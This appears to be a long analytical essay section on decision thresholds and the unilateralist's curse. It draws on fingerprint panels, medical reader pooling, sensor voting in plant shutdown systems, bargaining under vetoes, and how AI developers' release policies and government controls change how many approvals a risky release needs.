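In fingerprint analysis, the action is declaring that two prints come from the same person. A false go-ahead is the more serious error because it may help to convict an innocent person. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020, *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*) gave 36 professional examiners and 36 novices 24 matching pairs of prints and 24 very similar pairs from different fingers. The participants had 20 seconds for most pairs and unlimited time for four.

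| | Experts, 20 seconds | Novices, 20 seconds | Experts, no limit | Novices, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches declared, one person | 71% | 71% | 85% | 76% |
| False matches declared, one person | 8.5% | 50% | 2.8% | 60% |
| True matches declared, majority of three | – | – | 96% | 79% |
| False matches declared, majority of three | – | – | 0% | 71% |

Tangen, Kent and Searston's *Correction* (2023) gives the last figure as 71%, not the 79% in the original article.

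Majority voting worked badly for the novices. Going from one novice to a majority of three raised the false match rate from 60% to 71%, because a novice is more likely than not to call two similar prints a match, and majority voting amplifies that tendency. With 20 seconds per pair, majority votes among up to 35 novices caught more true matches, but the false match rate stayed at about 50%. By the formula, a large group of these novices should require about 61% approval even at κ = 1. If their errors were independent, requiring 22 approvals out of 35 would give a false match rate of about 9% and miss about 11% of true matches. Independence is doubtful when the same resemblance fools all of them, but the calculation shows that the poor result is partly due to the majority rule.

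The experts' 0% comes from only 24 majority decisions, because only three examiners judged each pair when there was no time limit. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Individual examiners made two false matches in 72 judgments, but these were on different pairs, so majority voting removed both. If both had been on the same pair, the majority would have been wrong about one pair in 24.

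*Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) uses majority votes in five datasets to examine how much the result depends on who sits on the panel. This matters because a threshold that suits the judges in the test may not suit later ones.

| Task | Judges | Cases | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 101 | 155 | 15,655 |
| Skin cancer | 40 | 108 | 4,320 |
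| Fingerprints | 36 | 44 | 1,584 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 89 | 94 | 8,258 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Two randomly chosen radiologists differed by an average of 13 percentage points in the share of cancers they caught, while two random panels of five differed by 6. The gap also fell from 13 to 6 points for dermatologists and from 17 to 10 for fingerprint examiners. The amount of evidence needed for a positive call, which Kurvers and colleagues call response bias, also varied less between panels than between individuals. For 71 of the 155 mammograms, two radiologists had at least a 40% chance of disagreeing, so whether a patient was recalled depended heavily on who read the image.

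A panel of five is therefore easier to replace than a single expert, and a threshold tested on one panel should suit another from the same profession better than one expert's threshold would suit a colleague. But two panels that agree may be making the same mistake. Kurvers and colleagues point out that pooling judges who are usually wrong also reduces variation, while making the decisions worse.

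Majorities also forecast more accurately than individuals. The forecasting data can't be used to choose k, though, because a forecast that some event will happen isn't tied to an action, so there is no clear difference between a false positive and a false negative. An agency could create that difference by deciding what it would do if the forecast were "yes", such as evacuating an embassy. It could then calculate both error rates from past forecasts and set a threshold for evacuating.

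### Sensors that vote to shut down a plant

Engineers have long made the same choice for refineries and chemical plants, where sensors trigger an automatic shutdown if a reading such as pressure goes too high. A sensor can miss a real hazard or trigger a shutdown when there is none. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the safety consultancy Kenexis, compares the common ways of combining sensors.

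Engineers describe a shutdown rule by the number of sensor votes needed to shut the plant down, whereas k is the number of approvals needed to act. If the action is keeping the plant running, a rule that shuts it down on M out of N votes requires N − M + 1 sensors to approve. "One out of two" therefore requires unanimous approval to keep running, "two out of two" requires approval from only one of the two sensors, and "two out of three" requires a majority either way. A false go-ahead means running through a real hazard, and a missed benefit means a false shutdown.

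Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for any such arrangement:

chance of missing a hazard = N! / [(M − 1)! (N − M + 2)!] × [(1 − β)λT]ᴺ⁻ᴹ⁺¹ + βλT/2

false shutdowns per hour = N! / [(M − 1)! (N − M)!] × [(1 − β)λ_S]ᴹ × Rᴹ⁻¹ + βλ_S

Here λ is the rate of hidden failures that would keep a sensor silent, T is the time between tests, λ_S is the rate of failures that make a sensor falsely signal a shutdown, R is the repair time, and β is the share of failures that hit all the sensors at once. The last term of the first formula applies only if M is below N, and the last term of the second applies only if M is above 1.

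Kenexis' figures correspond to λT = 0.066, λ_S = 4.5 per million hours, a repair time of 72 hours and no shared failures. The table compares them with the results of the same formulas when 5% of failures are shared.

| Votes needed to shut down | Approvals needed to keep running | Hazards missed, no shared failures | Hazards missed, 5% shared | False shutdowns, no shared failures | False shutdowns, 5% shared |
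|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | one in 25 years | one in 25 years |
| 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.14% | 0.30% | one in 13 years | one in 13 years |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 6.6% | 6.6% | one in 39,000 years | one in 500 years |
| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.43% | 0.56% | one in 13,000 years | one in 490 years |

Compared with a single sensor, a one-out-of-two rule misses fewer hazards but doubles false shutdowns, while a two-out-of-two rule does the reverse. A two-out-of-three rule reduces both errors, so plants that need high reliability but cannot tolerate frequent false shutdowns often use it. Shared failures remove much of the benefit of extra sensors. They double the chance that a one-out-of-two rule misses a hazard, and make false shutdowns under a two-out-of-two rule almost 80 times as frequent.

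The two best candidates are one out of two and two out of three, and the choice between them depends mainly on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false shutdown. Suppose a real hazard arises once in ten years and 5% of failures are shared. One out of two then misses 0.00026 fewer hazards a year than two out of three but causes 0.077 more false shutdowns, so it is better only if a missed hazard is more than about 290 times as bad as a false shutdown. A complete comparison would also include the price of the third sensor.

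Ye adds that false shutdowns can make a plant less safe. Operators who stop trusting the system may bypass it, and they can make mistakes during each restart. If operators bypassed the one-out-of-two system 1% of the time, it would miss 1.3% of hazards, more than twice as many as the two-out-of-three system. IEC 61511, an international standard for such systems, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns. A panel that blocks most good proposals may face the same problem if people start to avoid submitting them, so an organisation could also set a limit on missed benefits.

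These formulas are simplified. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of training slides, shows the fuller versions in the related standard IEC 61508, which distinguish shared failures that automatic checks detect from those they miss. The trade magazine PTQ (2024) prints a similar comparison of sensor arrangements and warns readers not to use its formulas for real calculations.

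### Decisions that happen only once

Engineers can test the same sensor every year, and radiologists eventually learn which patients had cancer. A committee deciding whether to release a gene drive or spray particles into the atmosphere has few comparable cases and may never learn whether it was right. It can still measure both error rates on the proxy cases and planted faults described earlier, but a good score there is much weaker evidence than a good score on real decisions with known outcomes.

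The number of cases needed rises steeply as the tolerable error falls. In the running example, a rule of four approvals out of five lets through about 0.28% of bad actions. To confirm that rate at 95% confidence, an organisation would need about 1,080 bad cases with no false go-aheads. The mammography test had 182 images in total, including both good and bad cases.

A small test can show that a rule is bad, however. If a panel approves 4 out of 20 planted hazards, its false go-ahead rate is at least 7% at 95% confidence. At κ = 20, false go-aheads alone contribute at least 1.4 to the loss, so never acting would be better. If the panel approves none of the 20, its rate could still be as high as 14%, so a handful of difficult cases can rule out a threshold but can't prove that one is safe enough.

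Outcomes can also be misleading when an action is a gamble. Suppose each of 20 actions has a 5% chance of a catastrophe 200 times as large as the benefit. Each is a bad bet, with an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 200 = −9.05, but on average 19 turn out well. If the actions are labeled by their results, judges who rejected all of them would be counted as wrong 19 times out of 20 on average, and the test would recommend a lower threshold. Such actions have to be labeled by what a thorough investigation found about the risk, even if no disaster followed.

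The judges may be unrepresentative too. People who volunteer for a test may be more careful than those who will sit on the real panel. Experts who are accurate on familiar cases may all rely on the same untested theory when a case is new, so testing them on familiar cases would underestimate how correlated their errors are. Judges who often agree with their colleagues tend to be more accurate, so agreement is one way to estimate skill when nobody knows the right answers, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

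A random split of the cases hides this problem, because both halves contain the same kinds of case. The organisation can instead choose k using one kind, such as past releases of foreign species, and test it on another, such as releases of genetically modified crops. If the best threshold is the same for both, it is more likely to hold for a third kind. If it differs, for example four approvals for one kind and two for the other, the past cases are not enough to choose k, and the organisation should rely on the ranges of κ and shared error it considers plausible.

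## Making a threshold bind actors who could go ahead alone

Even a well-tested threshold can fail if some of the judges are able to act without permission. Five laboratories might agree that three of them must approve before anyone releases a dangerous technique. If each laboratory already has the technique, the agreement works only as long as the laboratories that lose a vote accept the result.

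### What one defector does to the rule

Suppose the five judges of the running example adopt the three-of-five rule, but one of them will act on any estimate above 0, whatever the vote. This defector goes ahead with a bad action 15.9% of the time. Otherwise the defector counts as a rejection, and the action needs three approvals from the other four judges. That happens with probability 4 × 0.1587³ × 0.8413 + 0.1587⁴, or 1.4%. The false go-ahead rate is therefore

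0.159 + 0.841 × 0.014 = 0.170

With two defectors, the chance that at least one of them approves a bad action is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2%. The chance that both reject it but all three of the others approve adds 0.3 points. For d defectors among N judges, the general formula is

false go-ahead rate = 1 − (1 − p_B)ᵈ × [1 − A(k, N − d, p_B)]

| Judges who ignore the vote | Bad action goes ahead | Good action blocked | Loss at κ = 20 |
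|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 17.0% | 1.9% | 3.43 |
| 2 | 29.5% | 1.0% | 5.91 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% | 8.09 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | 9.98 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 11.57 |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how much the false go-ahead rate falls with each additional actor who agrees to follow the vote. The first lowers it by 8 points and the last by 14, so persuading the last holdout helps most.

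A higher threshold can't make up for a defector. With one defector, requiring four approvals instead of three lowers the false go-ahead rate only from 17.0% to 15.9%, the defector's own error rate. The loss is then 3.26, compared with 1 for never acting, which the group can no longer choose because the defector can act alone.

The problem is worse in large groups, where a vote would otherwise be very reliable. If the twenty nations in the geoengineering example judged a bad scheme independently and needed eleven approvals, they would go ahead about once in 15,000 cases. If one nation ignored the vote and acted on its own judgment, the scheme would go ahead in 15.9% of cases.

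The harm defectors do depends on how high they set their own bars for acting alone. If the defector in the group of five acts alone only on estimates above 1.90, which is the best bar for five lone actors at κ = 20, the false go-ahead rate is 3.3% instead of 17.0%. A group that cannot bind a member may still be able to make that member more cautious.

Some defectors are people the group never thought to include. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known it, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it, arguing that nuclear secrecy let a security elite set policy without public scrutiny. A unanimous agreement among the four governments would not have stopped them.

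### The principle of conformity

Under the principle of conformity, Bostrom and colleagues ask people who could act or block something alone, and who care about the common good, to reduce their chance of doing so to a level expected to remove the unilateralist's curse. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people can keep their own view of the action but should defer to the group when deciding whether to carry it out.

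Many norms would satisfy the principle. Letting the tallest person decide, for example, would remove the group's bias towards acting, but that person would still approve 15.9% of bad actions in the running example. Bostrom and colleagues consider three norms that are more plausible.

One way to bind such actors is to defer to existing laws and customs that discourage unilateral action. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice on publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped. Deferring to national law works less well for actions with international effects, because the country that views the action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If each of twenty nations let its own panel of five decide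 by majority, each panel would approve a bad scheme 3.1% of the time, but there would be a 47% chance that at least one did.

Another norm is to promote a majority vote among everyone who could act, accept its result and encourage others to accept it. This is the three-of-five rule with no defectors. The actors must know about one another and be able to communicate, which is often not the case.

The remaining norm needs no communication. Each actor imagines a majority vote among those who could act and goes ahead only if they think it would pass. Bostrom and colleagues say this will help even if actors predict the vote inaccurately, provided the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

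That condition is hard to meet. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common and one of the five judges has an estimate of exactly 0. At least two of the other four would approve a good action 98.6% of the time and a bad one 12.1% of the time, so the judge should put the chance of a majority, counting their own approval, at about 55%. A higher estimate makes a majority more likely, so imagining the vote never stops a judge whose bar for approving is an estimate of 0.

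It helps more if actors believe that most proposals of this kind are bad. If 90% are bad, then by the same calculation a judge should act only on estimates above 0.97, and the false go-ahead rate when any one of five can act falls from 57.8% to about 11.5%. It also helps if actors can see each other's decisions. A nation that knows nineteen others have examined a geoengineering scheme and declined it doesn't need to imagine how they would vote.

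### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote among the actors capable of carrying out the action, mainly because these actors are relatively easy to identify. But this group may be unrepresentative, since some actors may be excluded only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the means to do it.

A majority vote among only the capable actors could be useless. Suppose twenty organisations consider a bad action, and only those that estimate its value to be above 0 build the technology for it, which on average is about three. If they vote on the same evidence that led them to build it, they will approve unanimously. The vote is then equivalent to a one-of-twenty rule, and 96.8% of the time at least one organisation will have both the technology and approval to use it.

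The group can also be too narrow on moral grounds. Two of the three actors able to take an action might favour it while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. A wider vote might have favoured Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he should not leak them, but many people outside the government might have voted for it. Bostrom and colleagues' 2013 working paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. If the bosses defer to one another, the cartel survives and everyone else is worse off.

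Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, goes further and starts from the people affected. A decision is authorised if

total stake of those who consent ≥ θ × total stake of everyone affected

where a person's stake measures how much the decision exposes them to its consequences. Farzulla's principle is the case θ = 1, under which everyone with a stake must consent. Lower values of θ give majority and supermajority rules, which he treats as departures from the principle. If three laboratories each have a stake of 10 and a million residents each have a stake of 0.001, the laboratories hold only 3% of the total.

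Farzulla's weights help to establish whether anyone had the right to decide, whereas the skill weights discussed earlier help a group find out whether an action is harmful. A wider vote on a technical question need not be more accurate, because a large population may share the same few sources of information. One compromise is the division that Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest for drugs, in which the people affected set the costs of the two errors, and hence κ, while experts judge the evidence.

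There is also an argument for excluding some actors who could go ahead alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, four of which will accept a majority vote on geoengineering while the fifth will follow its own judgment whatever the result. It seems unfair for the fifth nation to influence a decision it won't respect, and excluding it might encourage others to comply. Excluding it does not affect accuracy if the other four still require three approvals. If the fifth nation approves, it acts anyway, and if it rejects, the action needs three approvals from the other four whether or not the fifth has a vote.

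### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in most situations. Many cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Countries already deal with shared problems such as pollution through long negotiations, where they exchange information and estimates and eventually overrule the less powerful objectors.

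He adds that society often relies on people acting on optimistic judgements. A researcher who uses computer screening to find a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should almost certainly send it on for testing, because the later stages exist to find such dangers. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs trying ideas that most people expect to fail.

Later checks lower the cost of a false go-ahead and therefore κ. If later trials caught 999 of every 1,000 harmful drugs and cost almost nothing, κ would fall from 20 to 0.02, and the five judges in the running example would need only two approvals to send a drug on. Real trials are expensive, which limits how far κ can fall.

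Armstrong names three areas where this protection is weak and people should take the curse seriously. The first is rare disasters, which institutions have had little chance to learn from. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where defenders of the work relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. The second is poorly regulated fields, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technology, especially when a large company can give it to so many people at once that governments would struggle to withdraw it. In 2016 he thought future AI would belong to all three categories, though the AI of that time did not.

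### The case for unilateral action

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs in most areas. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. According to the post, people already face strong pressure not to act alone, because they tend to conform, are loyal to their groups, and may be punished for dissent with anything from a lost promotion to execution. It argues that a general principle of conformity would add "one more source of drag on progress". The post accepts that some areas, such as weapons, need caution, but it holds that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. It concludes that anyone who wants to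 stop an action should argue from its specific harms.

Some of these examples do not count against the model. The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, but Tubman's opponents did not share her aims. A commenter on the post makes the same point about Ellsberg and Galileo, who defied the Catholic Church. Petrov declined to pass on a warning that could have led to a nuclear strike. His decision was closer to a veto, so it supports requiring several approvals before a launch.

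Semmelweis is a better example for the objection. Trying handwashing would have done little harm if he was wrong, while failing to try it would have led to many deaths if he was right. So κ was low, and a rule that let any one doctor proceed was probably close to the best one.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle. In the 2013 version, they say it is embarrassing for their argument to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember, and they give two ways in which unilateral action could have turned out well even though the curse is real.

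The first is luck. Acting on too little evidence can still turn out well, and the many cases where it did may not be independent. They may amount to a single successful bet on science and innovation that many people made together. If so, the record is no reason to reject the principle for future decisions.

Second, the curse may have offset an opposite bias, such as excessive deference to authority. If that bias persists, removing only the curse could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that scientists may now feel less pressure to defer, because they win prizes and honours for originality.

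In the running example, much depends on the pressure actors already face not to act. Suppose any of five actors can go ahead alone, and this pressure raises the estimate each requires before acting.

| Estimate an actor requires before acting alone | Bad action goes ahead | Good action blocked | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pressure) | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.58 | 11.57 |
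| 1.15 | 7.6% | 5.5% | 0.13 | 1.58 |
| 1.90 | 0.9% | 36.2% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 2.50 (strong pressure) | 0.1% | 70.8% | 0.71 | 0.73 |

At κ = 1, the loss is lowest when actors require an estimate of about 1.15 before acting. If pressure sets the requirement lower, they act too often, and if it sets it higher, they block too many good actions. At κ = 20, the best requirement is 1.90, so the same amount of pressure can be too much for ordinary innovations and too little for dangerous ones.

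Adding a majority vote without removing the pressure can block nearly all good actions. If five people each require an estimate of 2.50 before they will publicly support an action, a three-of-five rule lets through only 0.3% of good actions, compared with 29% when any one of them can act. The objection is therefore strongest where people already risk their careers by dissenting and mistakes do little harm, and weak where acting alone brings money or fame and the harm would be permanent.

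### When judges have interests of their own

People who might otherwise act alone will often accept a vote only if they can't be outvoted. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) cites work by Maggi and Morelli showing that, without outside enforcement, unanimity may be the only rule that members of an international organisation will respect. A group of independent states may therefore have to choose between a threshold of k = 1, which binds nobody, and k = N, which gives every state a veto.

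Vetoes are especially harmful if members object for reasons unrelated to the common good. Suppose each judge in the running example has a 10% chance of rejecting a proposal out of self-interest, whatever its merits.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Good actions passed by impartial judges | Good actions passed with some self-interested rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% | 64.8% |
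| 5 | 42.2% | 24.9% |

Self-interested vetoes cut the number of good actions a majority passes by about 7%, and the number a unanimous panel passes by about 41%. Better judgement can't solve this problem. If members judged perfectly but each had a 10% chance of vetoing out of self-interest, a good action would win unanimous approval 59% of the time with five members and 12% with twenty.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina model how groups reach agreement under such a rule. Each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. A member who would gain from a veto will still stand aside if

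gain from blocking now ≤ value of the next round × future cooperation lost by blocking

A member who blocks might gain 2 units now but lose 5 units of future cooperation. If the member values the next round at 0.6 of the present one, that loss is worth 3 units today, which is more than the gain, so the member stands aside. If the member values the next round at only 0.3, the loss is worth 1.5 units and the member blocks.

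The proposer can also ask for less. Each member will let demands pass only up to some limit, and the lowest limit determines the most the group can adopt, however many members oppose or favour more. The lowest estimate decides in the same way under unanimity, except that these limits reflect interests as well as beliefs.

Members may also have to trust one another. If a member loses s by holding back and gains b only when all the others hold back too, restraint is worthwhile only if the member thinks each of the others will hold back with a probability of at least (s/b)^(1/(N−1)). When s is half of b, this probability is 50% for two members, 84% for five and 96% for twenty.

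Van Elteren and Kleshnina also studied the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any country with decision-making rights can block a measure. In their sample of 366 working papers, the parties adopted 80% of proposed revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. Adjusting for the type of agenda item, the period and whether the proposal concerned a particular site reduced the gap from 42 percentage points to 28 (95% interval 17 to 41). In a smaller sample followed for two meetings, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to a measure. Many new proposals were therefore delayed rather than lost.

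The gap may have causes other than self-interested vetoes. Many revisions follow scheduled reviews, and new proposals may be more ambitious. But in some cases one country has clearly prevented a decision. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins, and in 2026 the parties still had not agreed on it. By contrast, a protected area in the Ross Sea, first proposed in 2012, passed in 2016 after revisions that met Chinese and Russian concerns.

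Some missed agreements come from poor information. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), language models voted on offers under a unanimity rule. They passed a deal that benefited everyone in 31 of 60 games when they saw the vote counts, and in 6 of 60 when they saw only a reminder of the rule (a difference of 41.7 percentage points, 95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). The result comes from a single game design and model setup, and human negotiators may respond differently.

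An agreement to hold back may also be easier to end than to form. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models binding agreements that every party must sign. In the version the paper describes as more realistic, any single party can end the agreement. The Paris climate agreement and most other treaties have withdrawal clauses of this kind. A promise by five actors not to do something dangerous therefore needs five approvals to begin and one withdrawal to end. If each actor had an independent 10% chance of leaving every year, the agreement would have a 59% chance of lasting one year and a 7% chance of lasting five.

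A record of agreement also does not prove that an arrangement is stable. Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained pairs of simulated parties to bargain repeatedly, and in one setting the pairs agreed in 95.1% of rounds. But in 99.7% of pairs, at least one party could have gained by departing from its strategy in some situation. Most of these opportunities arose after disputes, which the pairs rarely experienced.

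### AI developers

Several companies now develop the most capable AI systems, and each largely decides for itself what to train and release. If any one of them can create a danger for everyone, they operate under a one-of-N rule, with the added problem that they profit from releasing products. In the running example, if profit led each of five companies to lower its bar for release from 0 to −0.5, the chance that at least one released a harmful system would rise from 57.8% to 84.2%.

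A company can adopt a stricter standard for its own releases, but it cannot change k alone. If one of the five companies never released anything, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 57.8% to 49.9%. A good release would still happen 99.94% of the time, because one of the other four would make it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to promise more than this. Its policy for catastrophic risks required safeguards for its models whatever its competitors did, and according to Semafor it included a pledge to stop training a sufficiently dangerous model unless the company could be certain it would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

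The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

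This argument conflicts with the model of the curse, in which Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action's value does not depend on who carries it out. Under that assumption, a company that holds back loses little, because others will provide the benefits. Anthropic's argument assumes that it matters who is at the frontier. That may be true, but every company has an incentive to believe that its own presence there matters.

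The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, shows how such reasoning can go wrong. In 1939 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. triggered the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

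Anthropic's change left k at 1 and lowered the company's own bar when competitors go ahead. But version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, still commits the company to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If every developer made such a commitment and could check that the others were keeping it, the recommendations would bind them all. As with a treaty, though, one developer's departure could release the others.

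OpenAI has tightened its own requirements for particular models. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. In early August, it said it was pausing parts of its work on Astra, its latest model, but would eventually release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed work on a model because of cyber risks in particular.

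These decisions did not change k, because OpenAI set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, and no other company had to follow. In the running example, if one company of five raises its bar from 0 to 1.90, the chance of a harmful release falls to 50.0%, almost as low as if that company never released anything. Most of the risk remains with the other four.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how quickly automated AI development advances. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number as 1,324.

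The letter changes neither k nor anyone's bar, and as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, it does not call for a pause. The measures it requests might make a higher threshold possible later. By the earlier formula, if a company gives up half as much by holding back as it would gain from everyone holding back, each of five companies must be at least 84% confident that each of the others will hold back. Tools for checking who is training what could provide that confidence.

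The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also leaves k at 1. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor who can't block a release adds no required approval, but might still improve a company's judgement. If audits halved the noise in each company's estimates, the chance that at least one of the five companies released a harmful system would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%. It wouldn't fall if the audits only documented decisions the companies had already made.

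Government intervention has come closest to changing k. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted access after officials decided it had similar capabilities. In these cases, a release needed two approvals, one from the company and one from the government.

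In the running example, adding one government review as accurate as a company's own judgement would cut the chance of a harmful release from 57.8% to 9.2%, if the government's errors are independent. It would also block 15.9% of good releases. But if one of the five companies were outside the government's reach, the chance of a harmful release would be 22.5%.

Bringing that company under the rule would require its government's cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a self-interested state would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The answer depends on how far ahead one side is, how much the winner gains, and whether the potential cost of a catastrophe outweighs the expected payoff from racing. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which researchers' answers varied widely.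 At that risk, a state that compared only building superintelligence with never building it would expect to lose more than it gained by building if a catastrophe were more than 5.7 times as bad as success was good. A state that expected its rival to build it anyway would have less reason to hold back, because its restraint would not prevent the catastrophe.
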